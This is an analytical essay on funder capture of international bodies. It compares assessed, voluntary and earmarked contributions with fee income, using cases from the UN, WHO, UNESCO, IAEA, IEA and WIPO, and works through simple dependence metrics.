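# Independent revenue streams as protection against funder capture of international bodies

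## How international bodies are paid for and how money becomes control

An international body does shared work for many countries, such as setting technical standards or coordinating the response to an epidemic. Most such bodies live on money from their member governments, but a few earn most of their own income. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, charges patent applicants, and ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, charges fees tied to those names. Such income appeals to designers of new bodies because a government that pays a large part of a budget can threaten to stop paying. However, those who pay the fees may also want something in return. Proposals for an international body for artificial intelligence have made the choice between government money and earned income a practical one, though many of them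 leave out funding, as Curl (2024) points out in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*.

In 2016 a threat to withdraw funding influenced a decision by UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. The UN's list that year of parties to armed conflicts that commit grave violations against children included the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen. On 6 June, according to the American Society of International Law, Ban announced that he was temporarily removing the coalition from the list while the UN and the coalition reviewed the case together. Explaining his decision to reporters three days later, he cited the "very real prospect" that millions of other children would suffer if countries defunded UN programmes, "as was suggested to me" (United Nations, *UN / BAN KI-MOON*, 2016). The Saudi ambassador denied making threats. Ban said that coalition members also disliked appearing on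 the same list as terrorist groups (United Nations, *Content of report on conflict-affected children 'will not change,' asserts Ban*, 2016).

Daugirdas (2021), in *Funding Global Governance*, calls the admission unusual and suggests that Ban made it because his term ended that December and he would not have to ask Saudi Arabia for money much longer. Officials with years left to serve have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record probably undercounts such cases.

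Funder capture means that a body's decisions come to serve whoever supplies its money instead of its mandate. It is called fee-payer capture when the funders are the companies or people who pay the body's fees or levies. Governments create these bodies, so when the membership votes to change a programme or cut a budget, that is accountability to members, as the founders intended, and not capture. In the Yemen case, no assembly of members voted to take the coalition off the list. On Ban's account, a threat to funding for unrelated work, much of it relief in other countries, led to the removal.

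The route from money to control is often harder to trace. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes energy forecasts that governments and companies use in planning. AFP's *IEA feels the heat as Washington pushes pro-oil agenda* quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, as saying in July 2025 that "we will reform the way the IEA operates or we will withdraw". A month later, Axios' *Key energy agency goes back to the future* (2025) reported that the agency's next outlook would bring back a "current policies scenario", with a slower move away from fossil fuels, for the first time since 2019. This looks like capture, but some analysts had also found the agency's forecasts too optimistic about the energy transition, and Energi Media's *IEA to project continuing oil and gas growth as U.S. arm-twisting intensifies* relays a columnist's judgement that American pressure was only one factor.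 Wright was still threatening to leave in September 2026, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026), so any concessions had evidently not satisfied him. An outsider cannot tell from the forecasts alone whether the agency gave in to a funder or corrected a mistake, and it may well have done some of both.

### The kinds of income

An assessed contribution is the sum a member state owes each year under an agreed scale. The scale sometimes reflects what each member gains from the body. Curl's examples are the International Maritime Organization, which counts the tonnage of a member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization, which counts a member's share of trade. Members cannot choose how much they owe, but an international body cannot seize the money if they do not pay. In August 2026 the United States was about $5 billion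 behind on its UN dues, according to the Associated Press' *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). It had paid nothing in 2025 and was demanding sweeping reforms in exchange for its support. Refusing or delaying payment to gain influence is called withholding. Bodies can penalize debtors by suspending their vote, as the UN did with Lebanon in 2023, but suspension does not itself provide money for salaries.

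A voluntary contribution is money that a state, foundation or company gives by choice and can stop giving. By Daugirdas's figures, it made up more than 80 per cent of the World Health Organization's funding and more than 97 per cent of the International Organization for Migration's. Such money can disappear quickly. The OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* reports that total contributions to multilateral development organisations, core and earmarked together, fell 15 per cent from a record $107.6 billion in 2023 to $91.3 billion in 2024. The second Trump administration then withheld voluntary money from much of the UN system. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes the financial crisis that followed and argues that far-right governments elsewhere had long been using voluntary funding in this way.

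Earmarking is a donor's condition that its money go only to a named purpose. Donors have respectable reasons for it, since a legislature will more readily vote money for polio vaccines than for a general budget. But the conditions can go further. Daugirdas reports that some donors barred the use of their money in countries they had sanctioned, and others required the body to hire their nationals. She worries most about work that involves setting standards or judging members. Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80 per cent of the budget of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, and commentators linked that to the office's weak interest in human rights abuses committed in the name of counter-terrorism. The link is plausible, but it rests on inference, since nobody has published an instruction from either donor.

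Income from outside member states' treasuries can come from fees for service, licence fees or compulsory levies. A fee for service is the price of something a person or organization requests from the body, such as a patent filing. Curl's figures suggest that this income usually supplements a budget. The International Telecommunication Union drew 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget from cost-recovery work such as publication sales and radio filing fees, and the International Organization for Standardization took nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards. A licence fee is a charge for permission to carry on a regulated activity. A compulsory levy is a charge the law imposes on a class of payers whether or not they request a service, and the quantity used to calculate it, such as revenue or tonnes, is the levy base. Licence fees and levies both require a legal power to compel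 payment, which international bodies seldom have themselves, so they normally depend on national law or a treaty.

The last source is income from savings. A reserve lets a body keep working when other income falls, and an endowment is a fund large enough for its returns to pay running costs. Curl gives a national example, the US Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest from the assets it owns.

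The table sets out the usual pattern. Particular treaties and contracts depart from it.

| Income | Who decides the amount | Who can stop it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | Members together, through the scale | Any one member, by breaking its obligation | Within a budget year, though the debt remains |
| Voluntary contribution | Each donor | Each donor, lawfully | At once, or when the current pledge ends |
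| Earmarked contribution | Each donor, along with the purpose | Each donor, lawfully | As above, and the named project suffers first |
| Fee for service | The body or its members, through a price list | Customers, by not asking | Slowly if customers have nowhere else to go, quickly if they do |
| Licence fee | Whoever grants the licence | Lawmakers; a licence holder only by giving up the activity | Usually as slowly as the law changes |
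| Compulsory levy | Lawmakers or treaty parties, through base and rate | Lawmakers and courts; a payer only by default or by shrinking its base | Months or years, but suddenly if a court strikes it down |
| Reserve or endowment income | Markets and the body's investment rules | No payer; only someone with legal power over the capital | As fast as markets fall or the law changes |

### From money to decisions

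The best-known account of why funders get their way comes from the study of business. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) set out what scholars now call resource dependence theory. They examine how outside constraints shape an organisation, and count the concentration and availability of resources among the basic components of control. One of their two case studies covers the government's control of American defence contractors.

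When an international body depends on a few funders and nobody else would replace their money, any one of them can do serious damage by stopping payment. Managers know this, and they begin to avoid what a funder would dislike before it has complained. Daugirdas describes the same danger in staff who hold back criticism of a member for fear of losing its contributions. This kind of capture is hard to prove, partly because it leaves no record of a threat.

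In a textbook on organisations, Scott and Davis list two of the defences the theory also suggests. An organisation can grow large, which cushions it against failure and gives it more time to react, and it can keep alternative suppliers open. The theory's weakness is that it is imprecise. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) takes up the complaint, which Pfeffer himself made in 2003, that the theory is little more than an appealing metaphor. It is more useful to know how dependent a body is, and on whom, than simply to call it "dependent".

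Political scientists more often start from the members' side. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues treat states as principals and international organisations as their agents. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back. Agency slack occurs when an agent does too little or shifts policy towards its own preferences. Autonomy is the freedom to act that an agent still has once the principals' controls are in place, while discretion is the leeway that principals deliberately grant. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results.

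Hawkins and colleagues count an actor as a principal only if it can both grant authority and revoke it, so a campaign donor is not a legislator's principal, however much the money matters. By the same test, a company that pays fees to an international body is a third party. Hawkins and colleagues expect third parties to lobby the principals or to influence the body directly, and fee-payers can capture it either way.

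States that earmark are a harder case. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023) treat donors as principals. They argue that core money, which the body may spend across its mandate, makes donors pool their control and so dilutes each donor's influence, whereas an earmark lets a single donor restrict how the body uses that donor's money. That seems right for the earmarked project, since the donor grants the authority to spend and can withdraw it. But the argument does not apply to the rest of the mandate, which came from the whole membership. In the Yemen case, the threat was to money for relief and counter-terrorism programmes, but the decision it changed was about a list of violators.

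People worried about resource dependence see a body with thousands of small payers and savings in the bank as safe, but people worried about agency slack see that its members have lost one of their main means of disciplining it. Hawkins and colleagues observe that some critics think international organisations have escaped control, while others think they obey powerful states too readily. Revenue that frees a body from powerful states can also weaken its members' control over it, and members will probably not consent to a design that ignores this risk.

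### Four powers over money

"Independent revenue" can refer to the power to set the rate, collect the money, approve the spending or stop payment. A body may be free of outside control over one of these powers but not the other three.

The UN's history shows how much a single funding rule can affect who controls spending. Some of its early technical assistance programmes ran on voluntary money, but the rules prohibited earmarks. Donors chose how much to give and could stop, yet they could not individually direct the spending. Those rules changed from the 1960s, after states such as the Netherlands and Sweden had offered money for specific purposes. Columbia SIPA's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* finds that these states did not intend to move control from collective bodies to single donors. Control moved anyway some 40 years later, when earmarked contributions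 became dominant. Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, argues more generally that different funding rules are different modes of governance, and that voluntary rules do not fit easily with the traditional idea of multilateral control.

The weak point of assessed contributions is that members can withhold them. Members jointly set each member's share and approve the budget, but one that owes a large amount can still bring the organisation close to collapse by not paying.

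A body funded by fees may be open to outside pressure at every stage, from setting the fees to spending them. Member states that vote on the fees can refuse to raise them through ten years of inflation. Where national offices collect the fees, a government can delay the transfer. An assembly that approves the annual budget can keep staff from spending the money, and a legislature can repeal the law that authorizes the fees. The companies that pay may have none of these formal powers, but they can still lobby whoever sets the rate, sue, or take their business elsewhere if the law allows it.

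Some pressure on international officials has nothing to do with money. In 2017, Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, then the UN's High Commissioner for Human Rights, declined to seek a second term. Daugirdas quotes his fear that campaigning for one might mean "muting a statement of advocacy". He would have needed votes even if an endowment had fully funded his office.

### Measuring dependence

One simple measure of how dependent a body is on its funders is the concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of income from each payer. Economists use the same calculation to measure market concentration. A value of 1 means a single payer provides all the income, and values near 0 mean the income comes from many small payers.

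A hypothetical body receives and spends 100 a year. One state gives 22, another 18, a third 10, and fifty small states give 1 each. The index is 0.22² + 0.18² + 0.10² + 50 × 0.01², or about 0.096, which is roughly the figure for ten equal payers even though 53 states contribute. Two donors who supply 80 per cent of a budget, as Qatar and Saudi Arabia did at the Office of Counter-Terrorism, produce an index of at least 0.32 however they divide that share.

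The index leaves out what happens when somebody stops. For that a second measure is useful. It is home-made arithmetic and has no standing in the literature:

leverage = (what a funder can withhold in a year − what others and the reserve can replace) ÷ yearly spending

Suppose the other members of the invented body could find an extra 2 at short notice and the reserve could supply 3. The largest state can withhold 22, of which the body can replace 5, so its leverage is 17 ÷ 100, or 17 per cent. The second-largest state's leverage is 13 per cent. A small state that withholds its 1 has no leverage, since the body can replace the whole sum. If the two largest states act together, they withhold 40 and their leverage is 35 per cent, so a body may be able to tolerate each member's leverage alone but still be vulnerable to two members acting together.

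A reserve mainly delays a funder's leverage. For example, the same body might have savings of 30, with the other states still able to add 2 a year. When the largest state stops paying, the body draws 20 from savings in the first year, and leverage is zero. In the second year only 10 remains, and leverage is 10 per cent. By the third year leverage has reached 20 per cent, and a government that expects to stay in office for four years can wait that long.

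The two measures can also conflict. If five companies pay for the body instead, with shares of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent, the index rises to about 0.27. If they pay by choice, and the body can again replace 5 per cent of its budget, the largest company has leverage of 35 per cent. If a well-enforced law compels them to pay, the largest can withhold almost nothing and its leverage over the budget is close to zero, but the index is unchanged. Lawmakers now have the power to stop the money, and the companies' best way to influence the body is through them.

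Both figures count only money, and both depend on where one draws the boundary of the body. The United States supplies about 14 per cent of the IEA's budget, according to Industrial Info's *US Threatens to Leave International Energy Agency over Climate-Focused Forecasts*, so its financial leverage cannot exceed 14 per cent. But Wright was threatening to take the United States out altogether, and without its most powerful member the agency would lose standing that no reserve can replace. In the Yemen case, drawing the boundary around the staff who compiled the list of violators would have hidden the danger, because the money at risk belonged to other programmes for which Ban was also responsible.

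## Agencies funded by member states and what happens when a state stops paying

The United Nations has the best-documented system of member dues. Its regular budget pays for headquarters staff, political missions and human rights work, while peacekeeping has its own budget and a slightly different scale for dividing costs among members. Many of the UN's specialized agencies, which are legally independent and have their own members and budgets, copy the regular budget's scale.

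### How a budget becomes a debt

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, approves the scale every three years. The formula is based on national income, with discounts for poor and heavily indebted countries. No member pays more than 22 per cent or less than 0.001 per cent. The largest shares, according to Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), are 22 per cent for the United States, 20 per cent for China and 6.9 per cent for Japan. Schaefer (2026), in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, puts the smallest bill for 2026 at $34,504 and points out that a state paying it has the same vote in the Assembly as the United States. If the members split the budget equally, each would owe about $18 million, which many small island states could not afford. Charging by ability to pay lets a body include nearly every country,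 which is a large part of the case for member funding. The ceiling means the richest member pays less than its income would imply, but it also limits how much the organisation depends on that member.

Each autumn the Secretary-General proposes a budget to the Assembly's Fifth Committee, on which every member state sits. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for budget decisions, but the committee tries to reach consensus, so a determined government has more influence than its single vote suggests. Such a government can use the talks to change what the organisation does without withholding payment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) reports that China, with Russian support, tried again to cut numerous human rights posts in negotiations over the 2026–27 peacekeeping budget, and that delegations from Europe and elsewhere saved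 most of them. Budget votes keep a body answerable to governments, including those that want it to scrutinise human rights less.

UN members have 30 days to pay after receiving their bill. In 2026 only 55 did so, although 141 had paid in full by the end of September (Rao, *India concerned over UN liquidity, high arrears*, 2026). The American bill is $767 million, while India's is $35 million (The Hitavada, *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’*, 2026). The United States tends to pay late even when relations are good, because its fiscal year does not match the UN's, and China made a $641 million payment only in September. Together they owe 42 per cent of the budget, so the UN can run short of cash for much of the year even if both intend to pay.

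Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the preceding two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* (Brunnstrom 2026) reports that the United States owed about $4.6 billion for the regular budget, peacekeeping and tribunals at the start of February 2026. Schaefer puts its dues for 2026 at about $2.2 billion, so it owed roughly two years' worth. This comparison is loose because the legal test excludes bills that have only just fallen due. Still, a large debtor that wants to keep its vote has to pay something from time to time.

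In the late 1990s, the United States was in danger of losing its UN vote over unpaid dues. Congress responded with the Helms-Biden agreement, which released the arrears in exchange for UN reforms. One result, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026), was a lower American share of the regular budget. The threat of suspension helped to get the arrears paid, but the United States also obtained a permanent reduction in its dues.

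### The United Nations' cash shortage of 2025–26

By October 2025, with no American dues coming in, the UN could spend only 83 per cent of what its members had approved. Singapore complained about this on behalf of South-East Asian countries, according to a UN summary of the meeting.

A UN rule made the shortage worse by requiring the organisation to credit unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, even to members in arrears. Suppose a body approves spending of 100 but collects and spends only 80. It counts the other 20 as unspent and takes 20 off the next year's bills. If the next budget is again 100, the new bills bring in only 80 even if every member pays in full. One year's withholding therefore causes a second shortage the next year, and the body cannot build up a reserve when late money arrives.

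Under this rule the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about an eighth of its 2026 regular budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN will return only money it has received. The next day the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said regular-budget cash would still run out by September. The United States paid $725 million towards that budget in September, which reduced its regular-budget debt to $1.31 billion. But its peacekeeping debt had grown from about $2.25 billion in April to $2.95 billion.

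UN peacekeeping illustrates the loss of capacity. Yeo (2026), in *Written Testimony of Peter Yeo, President of the Better World Campaign*, says that the UN cut its peacekeeping personnel by a quarter in October 2025 and pulled more than 13,000 uniformed people out of conflict zones. Yeo's organisation campaigns for American support of the UN, but anyone can check these figures. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the force shrank from nearly 10,500 soldiers to just over 8,100. Secretary-General Guterres has since reported that it would need 1,500 to 2,500 more to monitor a ceasefire fully. The United States had been trying to end that conflict.

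It is harder to tell whether the pressure changed decisions. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a $3.45 billion budget for 2026 and eliminated about 2,900 posts. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* puts the budget $270 million below the previous year's. Yeo lists several provisions that the Trump administration had asked for, including a review of staff pay and an instruction to internal investigators to prioritise cases likely to end in discipline or the recovery of money. An American ambassador praised the outcome.

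In April 2026 American diplomats circulated more specific demands, making nine reforms a condition of releasing more money, according to a Devex report that Brunnstrom relays. They wanted changes to pensions, less business-class travel, fewer senior posts and a 10 per cent reduction in peacekeeping missions they considered ineffective. They also wanted to stop China from paying tens of millions of dollars a year into a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office. Arab News' *UN’s Guterres says money owed by US is ‘non-negotiable’* (2026) reports that Guterres called the American debt "non-negotiable". Yet the budget he proposed that October would abolish some high-level posts and downgrade 14 senior positions, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

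This could be a concession. But Guterres had launched his own cost-cutting programme, UN80, in March 2025, and an organisation short of cash would probably have shed expensive posts anyway. There is fairly good evidence that Washington influenced the UN's administration, because Washington asked for particular measures and then got some of them. There is much less evidence that withholding dues changed the UN's position on any country or conflict. Even so, a shortage forces choices about what to protect, and in December 2025 more than 40 countries complained that the cuts had fallen disproportionately on human rights work.

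Schaefer, who is at the American Enterprise Institute and has long argued for using American money as leverage, considers withholding payment historically the most effective way to impose reforms on the UN, and his main example is Helms-Biden. Yeo responds by pointing to 2010 to 2015, when the United States was mostly up to date with its peacekeeping dues and the UN adopted a support strategy that reduced the cost per peacekeeper by 18 per cent. Both chose examples that favour their own case, and neither can say what would have happened otherwise.

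Schaefer also criticises the Trump administration's approach. Its review of American membership in international organisations took more than a year, and it often gave no reasons for leaving one. A body that loses funding without learning what the funder wants can only shrink. Withholding can change decisions only if the funder makes a clear demand and the body believes its promise to pay once the demand is met.

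### The World Health Organization after the American withdrawal

The World Health Organization (WHO) was more exposed than the UN because it relied mainly on voluntary contributions. Its members had already tried to correct this in 2022 by agreeing to raise assessed contributions in steps, aiming to cover half of the 2022–23 base budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They then approved 20 per cent increases for both 2024–25 and 2026–27.

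The United States, which had owed 22 per cent of WHO's dues and had been its largest donor overall, left in January 2026. Two increases of 20 per cent turn each 100 of dues into 144, but without the American share only about 112 remains, unless other members take that share over. On this arithmetic, the departure cancelled nearly three-quarters of the gain from the reform. Other governments are not hurrying to replace the money. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany's draft budget for 2027 cuts global health funding and raises the country's assessed contribution to WHO only slightly.

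WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. 林 (2026) adds in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that headquarters went from 76 departments to 34. An internal document obtained by Reuters listed 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and a loss of 2,371, about a quarter. In September 2026 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that the organisation was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). He has a strong incentive to reassure the remaining donors, but the worst of the cuts may well be over.

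The United States announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025 and stopped taking part in talks on a pandemic preparedness treaty. The other members still adopted the treaty, the largest decision before them, that May. This is only one decision, and it was made by member states, which are harder to pressure than WHO's staff. The staff may have softened statements in the hope of bringing the United States back. Still, a government that has already left has few threats left to make, and it has given up its vote.

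China may gain some of the influence the United States gave up. It is now the largest assessed contributor, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 it promised an extra $500 million over five years, and it has put forward a candidate for director-general. 林, who is plainly hostile to Beijing, found no record of payment after 17 months. Even an unpaid promise could make officials careful not to offend China.

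Leaving WHO may also cost the United States more than staying. Yeo cites a report in *The Washington Post* that the administration was considering spending $2 billion a year on its own system of disease surveillance and outbreak response, about three times what the country used to give WHO and close to WHO's entire base budget for a year. Surveillance is hard to sell because a country with an outbreak may prefer to keep it quiet, and a warning that one government buys soon benefits all the others. Such work needs a funder that does not expect to recover the cost from users, which in practice usually means governments.

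### UNESCO and the American law on Palestine

A president chose to stop paying the UN and WHO, but US law required the cut to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. A 1990 law bars US funding for the UN or any specialized agency that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as member states. A 1994 law bars funding for UN-affiliated bodies that grant full membership as a state to a group without internationally recognised statehood. When UNESCO's members admitted Palestine in October 2011, the Obama administration could not waive either law and stopped paying at once. The same laws would apply to the World Intellectual Property Organization if it admitted Palestine, though its fee income would reduce the effect.

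UNESCO lost 22 per cent of its dues when the United States stopped paying. It cut its next two-year spending plan from $653 million to $507 million and appealed for donations to cover part of the difference. The United States lost its vote in 2013 and left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

None of this led UNESCO to reverse its admission of Palestine, which is still a member. UNESCO's World Heritage Committee later listed the old town of Hebron (2017) and ancient Jericho (2023) as Palestinian sites. UNESCO's officials could not have offered Washington a compromise, because under the law only undoing the admission would have restored the money. The law seems to have been more effective at deterring similar decisions at other UN agencies. Within days of the vote, the Palestinian foreign minister said that his government would not seek membership of other agencies for the time being, and Ban Ki-moon,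 then Secretary-General, warned that further admissions would cost those agencies money.

The gap also changed who had influence inside UNESCO. China became the largest funder, with more than 15 per cent of the assessed budget, and Yeo says that it pressed the agency to support vocational training in countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Such training fits UNESCO's mandate reasonably well, so this is weak evidence of capture. Congress nonetheless found it convincing and gave the president temporary authority to waive the ban, and the United States rejoined in 2023.

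The second Trump administration announced in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO again. The departure takes effect in December 2026, according to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*. UNESCO had prepared this time. Its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said on the day of the announcement that American money made up 8 per cent of the total budget, because other income had grown. But much of that income is voluntary, so UNESCO has become less dependent on the United States partly by becoming more dependent on donors who can set conditions.

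### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it also promotes peaceful uses such as cancer treatment. Members fund its regular budget according to a scale based on the UN's. Inspections are the largest item in this budget, which also covers administration and work on nuclear safety. A separate fund pays for technical cooperation, which provides equipment and training to poorer members. The agency sets a target contribution for each member, but payment is voluntary. Most of its work to protect nuclear material from theft also depends on voluntary contributions.

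The split reflects a bargain between members who care most about inspections and members who joined for the technology. It also funds the most sensitive work from the most secure income. Charging inspected states for each visit would work poorly, because a state could save money by asking for fewer visits. If one rival paid for the inspections, the inspected state would have good reason to question the findings.

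The International Atomic Energy Agency has had to ask for voluntary contributions when its inspectors take on a new task. In 2015 its director-general, Yukiya Amano, sought them for monitoring the nuclear agreement with Iran, which he estimated would cost €9.2 million a year. Private money has also shaped the agency's work. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million for a reserve of reactor fuel if governments added $100 million. They did, and the agency's board approved the reserve in 2010. The member states on the board could have refused, but without the gift the project might never have reached a vote.

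On one occasion, a threat to the International Atomic Energy Agency's finances was followed by something like a concession. In September 1982 the agency's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation and payments. It returned in early 1983, after the director-general, Hans Blix, gave an assurance that Israel remained a full participant. Blix could say this without overturning the vote, because rejecting a delegation's credentials at one meeting did not end the country's membership. The loss of American funding probably encouraged the agency to state this clearly, but so did the prospect of losing the member with the most nuclear expertise and political weight.

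The IAEA is in an unusually good position in the current crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025) describes a US budget request for 2026 that would have ended funding for most UN bodies. According to Schaefer, the same administration requested money for the IAEA. The US government wants inspections in countries such as Iran and cannot easily replace inspectors whom other governments accept as neutral. A member-funded body is safer when its largest funder needs its work, but this also gives the body a reason to keep doing what that funder values.

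### What large donors and earmarks do to agencies

These cases all involve a public quarrel, and detecting quieter influence requires a different kind of evidence. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, looked for it in aid payments. Ten of the Security Council's fifteen seats rotate among countries serving two-year terms. Using data from the second half of the twentieth century, they compared the aid a country received while it held one of these seats with the aid it received at other times. American aid rose by 59 per cent during a term and UN development aid by 8 per cent. The increases were larger in years of important diplomatic events, when votes mattered more, and their timing closely matched the country's arrival on the council and its departure.

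UNICEF, the UN's fund for children, appeared to account for the increase in UN aid. It relies on voluntary contributions, the United States has traditionally been its largest government donor, and all its executive directors have been Americans. American foreign policy therefore probably influenced where UNICEF spent money. The study cannot separate the effect of the donations from that of the appointments, though, and both can influence a body at once. It has a great advantage over the Yemen and IEA cases, because the timing of a country's council term has little to do with how much its children need help.

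Earmarking also affects how well projects perform. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) compared projects with and without earmarked money, using 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. Earmarked projects performed worse and were less cost-effective. The study used a statistical technique called instrumental variables to reduce the risk that this was simply because donors earmarked money for harder projects. They suggest that earmarked projects do worse because each donor wants its own reports, which take staff time away from the project. This suggests that donor control reduces an organisation's capacity to deliver good results. The technique's assumptions are difficult to test, but a similar pattern across five organisations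 is unlikely to be a fluke.

The largest sums at stake are voluntary contributions. In 2024 the United States gave the UN system $3.2 billion in assessed contributions and $11 billion in voluntary ones, by Schaefer's figures, while China gave $2.2 billion and $265 million. The United States provided more than half of what governments gave to the UN's refugee, migration and food agencies. Officials can turn down earmarked money, but doing so is painful. In April 2026 the UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, said he would not accept American money if it required recipients to follow the administration's expanded restrictions on abortion and other matters. Human Rights Watch's *UN Official Would Reject US Funds with Discriminatory Conditions* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that the money would "save millions of lives".

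Governments sometimes conclude that voluntary funding is too unreliable. A Kenyan-led international police mission to Haiti depended on voluntary contributions and never had enough people or equipment, partly because the United States did not deliver all it had promised. In September 2025 the Security Council adopted an American proposal for a larger force, with a UN office to supply it from the assessed peacekeeping budget. All UN members now owe a share of that office's costs. The United States owes the largest share, 26 per cent, and is still behind on its peacekeeping dues.

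## The World Intellectual Property Organization and its patent fees

Assessed contributions from member states supply less than 4 per cent of WIPO's income. Most of the rest comes from fees that companies, universities and inventors pay WIPO to handle applications for patents, trademarks and designs. In February 2026, while other UN agencies were cutting staff, a committee of member states backed WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, for a second term by 81 votes to 2, according to The Star's *Chief of UN intellectual property agency wins re-election* (2026).

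### The fees on one application

Patents are national, so a company that wants to protect a new battery in ten countries needs ten patents, and each country's patent office makes its own decision. The Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which began operating in 1978, lets the company start with a single international application. The company usually files at home first and then has 12 months to submit the international application to a "receiving office", normally its own national patent office. The international application counts as a filing in every country that belongs to the treaty. One of the larger patent offices then searches for earlier inventions and gives an opinion on whether the battery is new. WIPO publishes the application 18 months after the first filing, and the company generally has until 30 months after that filing to decide in which countries to continue.

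WIPO never grants patents. Applicants pay it for more time and an early view of their chances before they have to spend much larger sums on translators, lawyers and national fees.

The company pays the receiving office three fees at the start. That office keeps a transmittal fee for its own work, passes the search fee to the office doing the search, and sends the international filing fee to WIPO. The filing fee is 1,330 Swiss francs, plus 15 francs for each page beyond 30, less a discount of up to 300 francs for filing electronically. A 40-page application with the full discount brings WIPO 1,180 francs. WIPO also earns a handling fee if the applicant requests an optional preliminary examination, and a transmittal fee if the applicant files with WIPO directly. Individuals from many poorer countries pay a tenth of the filing fee.

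National offices, which are arms of government, handle most of WIPO's money before WIPO does. In 2018 WIPO was testing "netting", in which it and the offices settle only the balance between them. *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT* (New, 2018) describes this as a way to limit exchange-rate losses.

### Where the money goes

According to its *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27*, WIPO expects to take in 945.0 million Swiss francs over the two years. Fees from its patent, trademark and design systems make up 96 per cent of this, with patent fees alone making up 76 per cent, or 717.7 million. Member states owe 35.2 million. WIPO expects 560,100 international patent applications, so each should bring in about 1,280 francs on average. It puts the cost of processing one at 565 francs.

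The difference pays for much of the rest of the organisation. Each registration treaty has its own "union" of member states with separate accounts. If a union's reserves exceed its target, it also contributes to shared work, and the amount depends on how far its income exceeds its own costs. WIPO calls this excess "capacity to pay", and in 2026/27 only the patent and trademark unions have any.

| Union (millions of Swiss francs, 2026/27) | Income | Own costs | Contribution to shared work | Result after accounting adjustments |
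|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents (PCT) | 719.7 | 356.6 | 260.0 | +66.6 |
| Trademarks (Madrid) | 171.2 | 142.1 | 20.8 | −1.4 |
| Designs (Hague) | 17.4 | 37.2 | 0 | −22.0 |
| Appellations of origin (Lisbon) | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0 | −3.3 |
| Treaties that rely on state contributions | 36.2 | 64.7 | 0 | −32.4 |
| Total | 945.0 | 604.3 | 280.9 | +7.6 |

Of every 100 francs of patent income, about 50 cover the patent system and its administration, and 36 support other work. Most of the rest is surplus. The PCT fee is a fee for service, since nobody has to use the treaty, but more than a third of it works like a levy on patent applicants for work they did not request. WIPO can charge this much because the alternative is to file separately in each country from the start. Separate filing may well be cheaper for an applicant interested in only two or three countries, which limits how far WIPO could raise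 the fee.

### What a member state can withhold

The United States, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom are WIPO's joint largest state contributors. Each owes 2,278,950 Swiss francs for the two-year budget period, which is 6.5 per cent of all state contributions but only 0.24 per cent of WIPO's income. The United States can withhold 1.14 million francs in a single year, while WIPO spends about 443 million. WIPO could replace that money from its forecast surplus without touching its savings, so withholding dues would give the United States almost no leverage.

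If every member stopped paying its contributions, WIPO would lose income equal to only about 4 per cent of its yearly spending. Its reserve target is 232.8 million francs, or roughly six months' expenditure. According to WIPO's *General Report* (2025), El Salvador's delegate told the members' meetings in July 2025 that the 2024 surplus was 140 million francs and net assets were more than 700 million. Net assets include buildings, which WIPO could not easily spend, but the 2024 surplus alone was about four times what states pay in two years. Members were then about 10.2 million francs in arrears, which caused no crisis.

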